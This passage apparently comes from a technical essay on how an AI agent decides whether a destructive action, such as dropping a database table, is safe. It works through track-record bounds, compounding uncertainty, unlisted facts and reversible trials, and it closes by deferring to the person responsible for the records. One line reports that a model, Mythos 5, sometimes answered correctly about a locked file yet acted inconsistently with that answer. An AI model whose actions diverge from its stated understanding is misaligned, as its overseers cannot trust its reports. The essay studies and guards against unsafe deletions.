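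*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a narrower test that separates what a model answers from what it does. Its paired prompts differ in whether a file is locked. One measure is how much the model's answer about the lock changes between the two versions. The other compares the probability that the model gives to moving the file:

log P(move the file | unlocked) − log P(move the file | locked)

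A positive value means that the action varies with the fact. A model could pass the first measure and fail the second, much as Mythos 5 sometimes did in the AISI replays.

Pairs can also differ in what an action does. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) puts an agent in a familiar environment with one changed rule and asks it to report when it detects the change, with a penalty for reporting too early. A version of this test for databases could change whether deleting a volume also deletes its backups, and document the change only in the hosting company's manual.

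### What a good track record supports

An agent might instead point to its record, having dropped 300 tables without harming anyone. If each drop independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of n drops without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 3/n limit mentioned earlier is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 harmless drops, the agent can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. That is low enough to skip a ten-second check if somebody can rebuild the table in a minute, but if eight hours of work are at risk, the rate must be far lower, below 1 in 2,880.

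Even this bound depends on the agent learning about its failures. If reports of only 30% of the losses would have reached its record, the bound rises to 3/(0.3 × 300), or 3.3%. The bound also assumes that the drops are independent. If the agent dropped all 300 tables while cleaning up one abandoned project, they were all safe to drop for the same reason, so the record is closer to evidence from one success than from 300.

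The bound also holds only for environments like those the agent has worked in. Dropping 300 tables in disposable training containers, where there are no other users, is no evidence about dropping tables on a company's shared server. A long record on one company's servers also doesn't show what will happen after that company merges its databases with another's.

### When the list of facts is incomplete

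An agent can check every fact on its list and still be wrong, partly because small doubts about each fact add up. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, consider a pest-control program that declares ten zones clear, with 95% confidence in each. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one declaration is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An agent that relies on ten facts with the same confidence in each is as likely to be wrong about at least one, as the Active Epistemic Control bound showed.

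Neither calculation includes facts that nobody thought to list. McCarthy's qualification problem means there will always be such facts, and the agent can't prove that the facts it did list are enough. The claim that nothing else matters is a claim about what the agent hasn't seen. No command returns every fact that could make a deletion harmful, the way `ls -a` returns every name in a directory. Any procedure for finding such facts would have limits, and the agent would need another check to show that the procedure had missed nothing.

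Checking the listed facts again doesn't reduce the probability that an unlisted fact makes the action harmful. A track record can limit how high that probability could be, because failures count against the record whatever their cause, but this only works in familiar environments.

A reversible trial can also expose causes that nobody listed. Instead of dropping `bookings_old`, the agent could rename it and wait two months, which is long enough for monthly jobs to run. Any program that still needs the table would fail with an error, even one the agent had never thought of, and somebody could restore the name in seconds. This would be a poor method if a brief failure could do serious harm, for example if a hospital might be using the table to look up patients' allergies.

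Under the assume-or-check rule, how sure the agent must be depends on what it could destroy. Ramsey and colleagues describe two rules for deciding when to stop searching for a pest. Managers can declare success once the probability of absence passes a fixed threshold, such as 95% or 99%. This rule is easy to understand, but the threshold is arbitrary. Or they can keep searching until the cost of more searching exceeds the expected cost of being wrong. This is better in theory, but it requires putting a price on losses such as the extinction of a native species. Managers who can't set that price may reasonably ask for more certainty than the expected cost alone would justify.

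The same reasoning gives different answers for different tables. If somebody could rebuild `bookings_old` in a minute, a weak check that leaves a 14.9% chance of another user is enough, because the expected loss is nine seconds. If dropping it would waste eight hours of work, even a 2.4% chance is too high when another useful check would take ten seconds. Ramsey and colleagues also rearrange the clean-check formula to find how good a search has to be. To bring the probability of another user down from π to a target t, the agent needs

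d = (π − t) / (π(1 − t))

To get from 20% to 1 in 2,880, the agent would need checks that together reveal about 99.9% of other users. Three independent checks that each reveal 90% would be enough for the listed risk, but they would not change u.

If the table might hold the only record of customers' payments, even a very small u is a reason not to rely on checks alone. The agent should keep the table until someone has restored a separate copy and confirmed that it contains the records, and the person responsible for the records has agreed to the deletion.
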